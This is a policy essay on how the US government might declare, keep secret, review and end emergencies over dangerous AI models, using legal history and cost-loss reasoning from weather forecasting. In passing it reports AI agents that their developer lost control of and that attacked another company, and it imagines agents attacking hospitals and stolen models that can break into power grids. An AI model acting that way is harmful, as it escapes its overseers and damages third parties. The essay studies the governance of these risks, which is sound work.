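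The channel would be most useful in an accident. If AI agents from China were attacking American hospitals, a quick message with technical details, saying that a Chinese company had lost control of them, might keep the president from treating the attack as an act of war. But China could honestly deny responsibility and be wrong. OpenAI did not realise for days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a Chinese company might be just as slow.

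American officials can judge whether a Chinese model has reached parity without China's help if the model is public. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, had preliminary results on Kimi K3 less than two weeks after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models.

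The channel is least useful for checking the other two claims. A government that had stolen a model would deny it. One that had a decisive weapon might hide it to keep the advantage, and one that lacked such a weapon might bluff, as Soviet leaders did about their missiles. Joint testing of a disputed model would help, but China is unlikely to let Americans test a military system, so the president would still have to rely mainly on U.S. intelligence agencies.

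## Should the determination be public or classified?

If a president acted on intelligence about a foreign model, publishing all the evidence could reveal how American spies obtained it. The law requires a public declaration, but the reasons behind it can largely stay secret.

### What the law makes public

The National Emergencies Act requires the president to publish the emergency proclamation and send it to Congress, but the proclamation does not have to include evidence. If he relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he must also tell Congress why the situation is an unusual and extraordinary threat. Classified evidence can stay classified, and if someone sues, the government may show it only to the judge.

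An order against one company can be even less visible. The public read the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require the Secretary of Homeland Security to publish his evidence.

Presidential emergency action documents are even more secret. These are proclamations, orders and messages to Congress that officials draft in advance for a president to sign in a catastrophe. The practice began under President Eisenhower as part of planning for nuclear war. Records show that early versions would have allowed censorship and the detention of people the government considered dangerous. No president is known to have issued one, and Congress is not known to have seen the current set. It is also unknown whether any of them deals with AI.

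Drafting orders before a crisis is sensible, and bank regulators did something similar for First Republic in 2023. But nobody outside the executive branch can check whether a draft claims powers that Congress never granted. A president who used a draft to declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act would have to publish it, but the Act's publication rules would not apply if he claimed to act on his constitutional powers alone. Congress could reduce the risk of unchecked claims by requiring presidents to show any AI drafts to its intelligence committees.

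### The secret review system of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of frontier models with a classified standard:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities.
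2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

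The order does not require officials to publish their decisions or report them to Congress, though they may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Just Security, a national-security law forum, points out that the order also does not state the purpose of the 30 days. Press coverage suggests that officials would use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Officials then wrote a more detailed framework for these reviews but did not publish it. The White House said it had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) did report one provision, that the framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them. In mid-October, the Lawfare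 article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Outsiders also lost a source of independent information. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after the June order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the Associated Press reported in November that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings, while others hoped the move would bring the center more influence and money.

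The order does not explain why the tests must be secret. It refers to "new national security considerations" and promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Those are good reasons to classify test results and company data, and publishing the tests could also help developers train their models to pass. They are much weaker reasons to hide the framework's rules, especially from some of the companies that might have to follow them. Large developers previewed the framework, but open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for the framework to be published.

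### What the critics fear

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA helps write the test and then decides which models meet the threshold. No outside expert could tell if the NSA mistakenly held back a harmless model or cleared a dangerous one. Developers also cannot check that the NSA treats them equally, so they have less reason to volunteer.

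The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests. They would report whether a model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA's director would still decide. This might cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The centres don't rely on AI developers for money but do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

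The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations have early access and that no one outside the process knows how officials chose them.

Conner's main concern is that officials could cite security as a pretext. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and he accepts that the June restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate.

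He has better evidence that the voluntary system puts pressure on companies. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. If companies feel they cannot refuse, they need the same protections they would have under a compulsory system, including a written reason and a way to appeal.

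### The encryption scare

A case in late November 2026 tested these arguments. Anthropic had used an unreleased model to study lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption standards rely on these methods because powerful enough quantum computers could break older ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
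| November | Anthropic privately shows its findings to outside cryptographers and the government |
| 26 November | The journal Nature publishes a story speculating about a major breakthrough |
| 29 November | A website appears for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts, and rumours spread |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its findings, and the panel finds no practical break |
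| 2 December | The NSA warns of discoveries that affect encryption now in use, without giving details |
| 3 December | Bitcoin falls by more than 10% |

The best reason for secrecy is that publishing a weakness helps attackers until defenders have fixed it, but this did not apply to Anthropic's findings. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the panel found the new attack would need more computation than known attacks. Secrecy may be better justified for whatever the NSA was warning about. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the NSA meant Anthropic's work, because the agency referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged.

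How long secrecy is useful depends on how long the repair takes. A company can often fix a browser flaw in days, but replacing encryption takes years, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. It would not be safe to rely on keeping an attack secret for that long, because another company's model, or a foreign government's, might find the same attack.

Protecting intelligence sources is a good reason to withhold evidence, but it rarely requires hiding the conclusion. When President Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in 1949, he did not explain how American scientists had detected it.

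The scare gives less support to the argument that secrecy prevents panic. One post linking to the panel's website had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and some people guessed that a huge discovery was coming. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) links the fall in Bitcoin to the NSA's vague warning, though the price had already been falling for months, so the warning may not explain the whole drop. Still, investors could read Anthropic's paper to judge whether it threatened Bitcoin, but they could not read the NSA's secret evidence.

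The government's messages were hard to reconcile. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes the NSA describing a "significant threat", while the NSA and two other offices said in a joint statement that they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". These could both be true, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, so even a distant threat matters for secrets that must last for decades. The government could have briefly explained this difference in public without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

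People outside the government also need reasons before they will act. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites, but did not say whether anyone had broken them. The agency can require its contractors to comply, but a hospital or small bank would have to decide whether to pay for an early replacement without knowing how serious the problem was.

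Publication also let experts correct exaggerated claims about the lattice findings. The NSA has used AI for months to examine encryption standards and keeps the results secret, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), which relays reports by the New York Times and the Financial Times. Outside cryptographers therefore cannot check those results for mistakes.

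According to the same reports, the NSA privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied this. The request may have been wise if the discoveries were dangerous. But the government has published no finding, legal basis or end date for it, so the public cannot tell whether it was a reasonable precaution or an attempt to keep useful attacks for American spies.

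### Four ways to keep part of it secret

The government could publish its finding and put the sensitive evidence in a classified annex. The public part of an AI order should at least name the model, the restriction, the legal basis and the end date. De Mooy would add the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. She points out that export rules have long worked this way, with published limits on encryption strength and classified methods of assessment.

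Only people who can read the classified annex can detect a false claim in the public summary. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out doubts and disagreements in the classified version. Some members of Congress could have compared the two, but few senators read the full classified document before voting on the war. An inspector general should therefore have to compare the summary with the annex and say publicly whether the summary is fair.

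Under delayed publication, the government would publish the evidence after a set period. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. In 2025 they also began naming the affected product within a week of reporting the flaw. Officials could similarly announce at once that an AI model can attack a certain kind of system, then explain how after a repair or at a fixed deadline.

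Anyone with the right expertise could eventually detect a false claim, but possibly too late to help a company that had lost its customers. An independent panel could check the evidence during the delay, as the panel of cryptographers did. Chris Peikert, a member of that panel, also wants AI companies to report failed attacks, which would help outsiders judge whether a frightening success was typical or the best of many attempts. Because a temporary secret could easily become permanent, officials should have to justify any extension in writing.

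*Briefing congressional leaders.* For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may brief only the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the intelligence committees, eight people in all. This is fast and limits leaks, but the eight would struggle to detect a false technical claim. After a 2003 briefing on secret NSA surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff. An AI law should let the eight bring technical advisers with security clearances and question the testers directly.

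A judge reviewing the determination can read secret evidence and block an order, as in the sealed hearings for failing financial companies. But this protects against false claims only if the judge examines the evidence closely. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal plane crash that the justices had not read. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained no obvious military secrets.

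Even a judge who reads everything may miss errors if only the government presents a case. Judges approved all four of the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

A company that can respond to the evidence is more likely to expose a mistake. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a Chinese-owned company should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president made it sell its wind farms near a naval site. An AI developer could often answer classified evidence too, because it knows its own model and could repeat the government's test. The court could let a few of the developer's engineers and lawyers with security clearance see the test, while withholding the names of any spies. If the case depended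 on a spy's report about a foreign theft, the developer could say little, and the judge would need an independent expert to question the intelligence agency.

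## How should an AI emergency end?

An American national emergency ends when the president terminates it, when he lets it lapse after a year, or when Congress passes a law to end it. The president controls the first two and can veto the third, so an AI emergency would probably last as long as presidents wanted it to.

### Why American emergencies last

To extend an emergency, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before the anniversary. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that the emergency ends automatically without this notice. The notice can be very short. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues",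 according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that in January he had renewed his energy emergency with no new explanation.

Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act to prevent outdated emergencies from staying in effect. In 1973 a Senate committee had found four, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, according to Little, writing for History.com. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Of these, 47 were still in effect, meaning they were less than a year old or had an up-to-date renewal. Twenty-four of those were more than ten years old, and the oldest, over Iran, dates from 14 November 1979.

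The exact number of emergencies depends on whether one counts a few with no recorded renewal. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the total at 48 or more earlier in the year. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Trump declared another on 27 August, over foreign equipment in the power grid.

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions this way, because a measure with legal force must go to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act to comply in 1985, and ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

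In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Truthout notes that past reviews found no evidence that Congress had done this properly. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official who worked on the post-2001 sanctions, argues convincingly that nobody decided to make the powers permanent, but that letting them lapse was "unthinkable" and reopening them was "problematic".

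Emergencies declared over a single event have tended to end. The H1N1 influenza emergency apparently lapsed after a year because nobody renewed it, and the suspension of federal wage rules after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. Emergencies over a hostile government or a continuing threat usually go on, because a president can always say the threat remains. An emergency over what AI models can do would be one over a continuing threat.

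### Shorter clocks

Most reform proposals would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless legislators vote to keep it. They differ mainly in how long the president or governor may act alone.

| Law or proposal | Time before a vote is needed | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| REPUBLIC Act, from Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden (2019) | 72 hours | Congress |
| Kevin Frazier's proposal for AI emergencies | About 14 days | State legislature |
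| Cato Institute proposal (2022) | About 20 days, or 90 under IEEPA | Congress |
| Pennsylvania's constitution | 21 days | State legislature |
| Kentucky law | 30 days | State legislature |
| ARTICLE ONE Act, from Senator Mike Lee (2019) | 30 days, then every year | Congress |
| Guarding Congressional Authority Act, from Representative Tom Reed (2019) | 60 days | Congress |
| California's AB 1835 (2026 bill) | 90 days | State legislature |
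| National Emergencies Act | No vote needed; the president renews yearly | Nobody |

Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations on Presidential Emergency* describes the 72-hour bill, and Cato Institute's *Emergency Exit Strategy* compares it with the other two bills from 2019. The ARTICLE ONE Act would also require a yearly vote on existing emergencies, according to the ACLU of Tennessee. It cleared committees in 2024, but nobody had reintroduced it in the current Congress when Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* was written. On 20 November, Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urged Congress to take the opportunity to begin setting limits. Diamond was much more pessimistic in April, because Trump would almost certainly veto any such bill. The midterm elections have not removed that obstacle.

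In his Cato Institute article, Frazier proposes that a state's AI emergency declaration expire after a fixed period, even if legislators have approved it. Each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence.

Governors can get around a time limit on emergency powers by using a different law, as Michigan's did during the pandemic. One state law required the legislature's approval to continue an emergency beyond 28 days. When legislators refused to extend the emergency past April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law with no time limit, until the state's supreme court struck that law down in October. A limit on AI emergencies would be equally weak if the president could switch to another statute.

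Pennsylvania had its own version of the *Chadha* problem. Its legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency in June 2020, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution. In 2021, voters approved constitutional changes that let legislators end an emergency without the governor's signature and stop the governor from declaring a new one on substantially the same facts. Presidents have replaced emergencies in a similar way. When a federal emergency over Russian uranium was about to expire, President Obama declared a new one that protected the same property.

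Sixteen states have shifted emergency powers from governors to legislatures. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that most of these changes paralyse the response to a crisis without making governors more accountable. One of his concerns is that legislators may not return in time to approve an extension. Congress has a similar weakness, since it usually takes most of August off. An AI law with a 14-day limit would need to recall members automatically and guarantee them a vote, or a useful order could lapse because Congress was in recess.

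### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 2001, Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter system. His 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution* would let the president act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of legislators could extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and all later ones 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

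Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company reports that thieves have copied a model able to break into power companies' networks. The president declares an emergency and, under a law written for the purpose, orders data centres to search for the copy. The table assumes that the president can act alone for 14 days and that every member of Congress votes.

| Date | Votes needed | What officials know |
|---|---|---|
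| 1 March | None | The model is missing |
| 15 March | 218 in the House, 51 in the Senate | Searches have found nothing |
| 15 May | 261 and 60 | Investigators have deleted one copy, and half of power companies have repaired their systems |
| 15 July | 305 and 70 | There has been no attack, and nine in ten companies have finished repairs |
| 15 September | 348 and 80 | Anyone can download a different model with similar abilities |
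| 15 November, and every two months after | 348 and 80 | No change |

The first extension would probably pass easily. By 15 July, 31 senators could end the emergency by refusing to extend it, and by 15 September, 21 senators could. The president could not veto that result, because the emergency would expire automatically. Automatic expiry solves the *Chadha* problem without a constitutional amendment.

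The rising thresholds also push Congress towards ordinary legislation. A contested bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate and a simple majority in the House. From July, it would therefore be easier to pass a permanent law requiring data centres to check their customers than to extend the emergency for two more months.

The schedule's weakness is that it measures political agreement, which may not match the level of danger. If investigators learned in September that the thieves were preparing an attack, the 21 senators might change their minds, but a company that wanted the searches to stop would need to persuade only a few of them. A determined majority in a later Congress could also evade the system by repealing the thresholds or granting the same powers again through an ordinary law, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

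### A danger that does not recede

An emergency that lasts "while AI systems can attack the power grid" would never end, because an AI capability, unlike floodwater, stays and spreads. Freely downloadable models have recently been only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, so a capability that only one company has today may be on thousands of computers by next year.

The House report behind the International Emergency Economic Powers Act said that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief" and different from ordinary continuing problems (quoted in Reason, 2025). Similarly, Meryl Justin Chertoff of Georgetown Law School says in Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) that an acute problem at some point becomes a chronic one, which legislators should handle with more deliberation. For AI, that point comes when people have had a reasonable chance to prepare for the capability,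 even though it still exists.

An AI emergency should therefore end when the gap between the capability and society's defences has closed, or when emergency powers can no longer help to close it. Officials could choose from five exit conditions when they issue the order:

- *A fixed vulnerability.* Independent testers repeat the original attack and it fails. This suits an order about one software flaw or one jailbreak. The Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic after the company had trained a new filter. It does not suit a general ability to find flaws, since the model may soon find another.
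- *Verified containment.* The system has stopped running, and records from the developer, its cloud providers and any victims show no other copies. OpenAI could have met this condition after the Hugging Face attack by proving that it had shut down the research prototype. After a theft, nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.
- *Defences in place.* A set share of the likely targets, such as nine in ten power companies on a published list, have made repairs and passed a test attack. This is the best measure of the gap, but a few slow companies could keep the emergency open. It also fails where repairs take years, as they do for encryption.
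- *Ordinary legislation.* Congress passes a permanent law that deals with the danger, and the emergency powers give way to it. If Congress did nothing, this condition would never be met, so it cannot be the only one.
- *A measure that no longer works.* Equivalent models are so widely available that restricting this one has little effect.

The last condition would end an order even though the danger might be at its greatest, because by then the order would be depriving hospitals and security teams of a useful model while attackers used another. Officials should shift their effort to defence, and might need a different order to support it.

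This condition is also the easiest to abuse. A developer could claim on the first day that its rivals' models were just as dangerous, much as Anthropic did in June. The claim may be true, so independent testers should compare the models on the same tasks and check how much computing power the alternatives need. Most criminals could not run a downloadable model that needs a large data centre, so restricting a model that is easier to use could still slow them down.

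No single exit condition works in every case. In the stolen-model example, containment would never be certain, so an order that required proof that no copies remained would still be in force in November. An order tied to defences reaching the nine-in-ten mark could end by 15 July, when most of the searching was done and two months before a comparable model became public.

Any exit rule should cover both the declaration and the orders issued under it. In 2014 President Obama removed the main provisions of a 2003 emergency order protecting Iraqi assets, but he left the emergency in place. President Trump renewed it in May 2026. If an AI declaration stayed in force after its orders ended, a later president could issue new orders without having to show that anything new had happened.

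### How the proposed orders would end

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the draft that the U.S. House of Representatives posted, provides no way for an emergency order to end. A company must preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary of Homeland Security then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary does not have to check whether the danger continues, and the order has no expiry date.

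The company can go to court only within 60 days of the order. If its engineers fixed the fault on day 70, the company would have no procedure under the bill for asking to restart the model. The Secretary could probably withdraw the order, but he would have no duty to consider doing so.

California's plan includes a duty to withdraw an order once the danger has passed and a later investigation, which could show whether the order lasted too long. The duty to withdraw may be weaker than it sounds. According to CalMatters' *AB 1835*, California law already requires the governor to end any state of emergency at the earliest date that conditions warrant, yet the COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, found in *Improving Legislative Oversight of Emergency Authorities* (2025) that oversight of the state's emergency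 laws was inadequate.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining an expiry date with a condition for ending the emergency, because its 90-day orders must list what would lift them. But the Commerce Secretary could keep renewing an order on new findings without a vote in Congress, much as health secretaries have kept renewing the opioid emergency. Requiring a vote at the second or third renewal would leave the early decisions to officials who can act quickly, and would involve Congress once the problem was no longer new.

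### Could a developer wait it out?

A fixed end date gives developers and thieves a reason to wait. A company under a 90-day order could leave the fault in its model unfixed, prepare its next model and switch the old one back on when the order expired. It might also hope that a new administration would be less interested in renewing the order. Thieves could hide a stolen model until the searches stopped.

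Waiting out an emergency order is expensive for a developer. Customers move to competitors within days, and a frontier model that has been off the market for three months may be out of date when it returns. A company that can end the order early by fixing the problem will usually prefer to do that, unless the restriction costs it little, such as a ban on one rarely used function.

The renewal rule can deal with much of the remaining problem. An unrepaired fault is current evidence of danger, so a company that waited for an order to expire would give the government grounds to renew it. The law could also pause the order's time limit while a developer withheld logs or refused to give testers access, as long as a judge agreed that the developer had caused the delay. This depends on officials being willing to renew, and a government that did not want to confront a popular company could let the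 order lapse. Requiring the Secretary to publish his reasons for letting an order lapse, as well as for extending it, would make that harder to do quietly.

None of this would deter thieves, who lose nothing by waiting for an emergency order to expire. The order can give time to repair likely targets. Once the repairs are done, police and ordinary security rules have to deal with the stolen copy.

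## How can a government avoid both false alarms and paralysis?

A government that demands more evidence before acting will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also miss more real emergencies or reach them too late. Critics have accused the WHO of declaring one health emergency too early and others too late. No threshold prevents both errors, so officials have to decide how much evidence each measure requires. Weather forecasters have studied the same problem since the early twentieth century.

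### The cost-loss rule

A road crew must decide whether to grit before a possible frost. Gritting costs *C*, whether or not ice forms. If the crew doesn't grit and ice forms, the loss is *L*. When the probability of ice is *p*, not gritting costs *p* × *L* on average, so gritting is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *C* / *L*.

Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, sets out this rule in *Predictability and economic value*. The threshold is often low. Studies he cites put *C* / *L* at 0.125 for gritting roads and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners, so an orchard owner might sensibly act on a 2% chance of bad weather.

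An emergency order rarely prevents all the harm, so the useful figure is the loss it would avert. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on power grids would cause $200 billion in damage, and restricting the model would avert 80% of it, or $160 billion. The numbers in this section's calculations are illustrative.

- A short suspension that costs $2 billion is worthwhile if the probability of an emergency is above 2 / 160, or 1.25%.
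- A long halt that costs $80 billion is worthwhile only above 80 / 160, or 50%.

The halt makes sense only if it averts more damage than the cheaper suspension. If the suspension averted 30% of the loss, or $60 billion, the halt would avert another $100 billion at an extra cost of $78 billion. The halt would then be the better choice only if the probability of an emergency were above 78%. To justify a halt, officials therefore have to show that an emergency is likely and explain why a milder measure would do much less good.

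### How much one alarm proves

To apply the rule, officials must estimate the probability that a case is a real emergency. For this they need both the test result and the base rate, meaning how common real emergencies are among the cases they examine.

Suppose 1% of cases are real emergencies, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the test flags 90 of the 100 real emergencies and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so the probability of an emergency after one alarm is about 15%. Most alarms are false even though the test is fairly accurate, because harmless cases are so much more common.

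A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that an error in one test does not make an error in the other more likely. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real emergencies and wrongly confirm about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so the probability of a real emergency after two alarms is about 77%. But a government that required both alarms would miss 19% of real emergencies instead of 10%.

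The improvement is much smaller if both tests rely on the developer's data. If faulty logs caused the second test to repeat half of the first test's false alarms, about 248 would remain alongside the 81 real emergencies, and the probability that an alarm was real would be only 25%. If the second test repeated all of the first test's results, the probability would stay at 15%. Both tests could also miss a real emergency if the developer deleted a log they relied on.

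Nobody knows the true base rate for AI emergencies. The next table shows how much the answer depends on it, using two independent tests.

| Base rate | Probability after one alarm | Probability after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

One alarm is enough to justify the $2 billion suspension in every row, though the base rates differ by a factor of 100. People who disagree strongly about the danger could therefore still agree on the suspension. The $80 billion halt needs one alarm at the highest base rate, two at the middle one, and more than two at the lowest, so they would not agree on it.

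### Matching the measure to the evidence

With a base rate of 1%, the two calculations together give a graduated response.

| Evidence | Probability of an emergency | $2 billion suspension | $80 billion halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1% | No | No |
| One alarm | 15% | Yes | No |
| Two alarms from partly shared data | 25% | Yes | No |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| One alarm, then an independent test that finds nothing | 1.9% | Only just | No |

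After one credible alarm, officials should take steps they can easily reverse, such as the short hold in the three-key design or a suspension of a few days. A long halt should wait for confirmation that does not rest on the developer's data alone.

This arrangement also reduces the harm of requiring a second test. The halt would still not be triggered in 19 of every 100 emergencies, but nine of those would have set off the first alarm, so the suspension would already be in force. The other ten would get no response, the same number as with a single test.

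Officials may also fail to decide because they fear being wrong or do not want to fight a popular company. The law should set a default for such cases, and the default should risk the less expensive mistake. After one alarm, the suspension costs $2 billion and averts an expected $25 billion in damage (about 15% of $160 billion). So if the responsible official does nothing for, say, 24 hours after a credible report, a short suspension should begin automatically. The halt would cost $80 billion to avert the same expected damage, so it should never begin by default.

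An automatic suspension also needs an end date, or officials could keep a company closed by doing nothing. In the three-key design, the suspension lapses if the expert boards do not vote. That protects the company, but a missed meeting could allow a dangerous model to be released. The boards therefore need enough time and access to complete the second test before the deadline.

### Would people stop listening?

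About 85% of the suspensions in this example would be false alarms, even though officials had followed the rule correctly. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is 60 / 600, so the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. Up to nine in ten of his calls could be false under this rule, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

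Roulston and Smith then change the model so that people ignore more warnings as false alarms become more common. This raises the best threshold for a warning above the cost-loss ratio, *C* / *L*. In one version, with a ratio of 1% and users who were only slightly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was a probability of about 30%. But when the event was rare and users were very intolerant, a higher threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%. Such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare. If AI emergencies are rare, a higher threshold might do little to improve the public's response.

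Much of the real-world evidence comes from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher. They controlled for other factors, but casualty records do not show whether victims had ignored a warning.

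For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people about their behaviour within a month of a tornado warning. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. Yet about 65% of respondents thought there were few or no false alarms where they lived, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. People are unlikely to have reacted to a ratio they had not noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge "significant caution".

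Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) cite another study that found no effect on people's intention to shelter.

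The studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible but leave its size very uncertain. They do not support simply warning less often, because missed events also damage trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warning system made errors trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice affect casualties about equally, so they doubted that forecasters could save lives by trading more of one for less of the other.

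A tornado warning works only if people choose to take shelter, but a developer must obey an AI suspension order whether or not the public believes in the danger. Public trust would matter more when the government asked hospitals and power companies to repair their systems or asked legislators to extend an emergency.

Officials can preserve some trust after a false alarm by explaining why it happened. In the briefing note *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) says that one false alarm usually does not weaken the response to the next warning if people understand the reason for it. Repeated false alarms are riskier. She compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not wasted just because the house did not burn down.

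Giving the probability may help as well. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, with seven forecasts for each. Students who saw percentages understood the danger better, made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw the usual "watches" and "warnings". Students who saw colour codes trusted the forecasts least and overestimated the likelihood of a tornado. This is a reason to be cautious about colour-coded AI alerts like China's, although the students were risking points in a game and most of them probably had no experience of tornadoes.

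### Where the rule strains

Richardson's rule works best with reliable probabilities. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts and correct their errors, but officials dealing with AI have no such record. Even basic measurements of a model's abilities can be very uncertain. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed widely. Officials should therefore use a range of probabilities and check whether their decision changes within it.

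The rule also assumes the decision-maker cares only about average costs over many decisions. An orchard owner who loses one crop can recover in later years, but a government might face only one AI catastrophe, and it has reason to spend extra to avoid one from which the country could not recover. Converting deaths or lost freedoms into dollars is also a political judgement that no formula can settle.

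Some emergency measures are themselves dangerous. If hospitals were using a model to detect intrusions, suspending it during an attack might avert only 20% of the damage instead of 80%. The probability of an emergency needed to justify the $2 billion suspension would then rise from 1.25% to 5%. If the suspension made the attack worse, no probability would justify it. Sabotaging a foreign data centre has a similar problem, because it could start a war.

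### Better safe than sorry?

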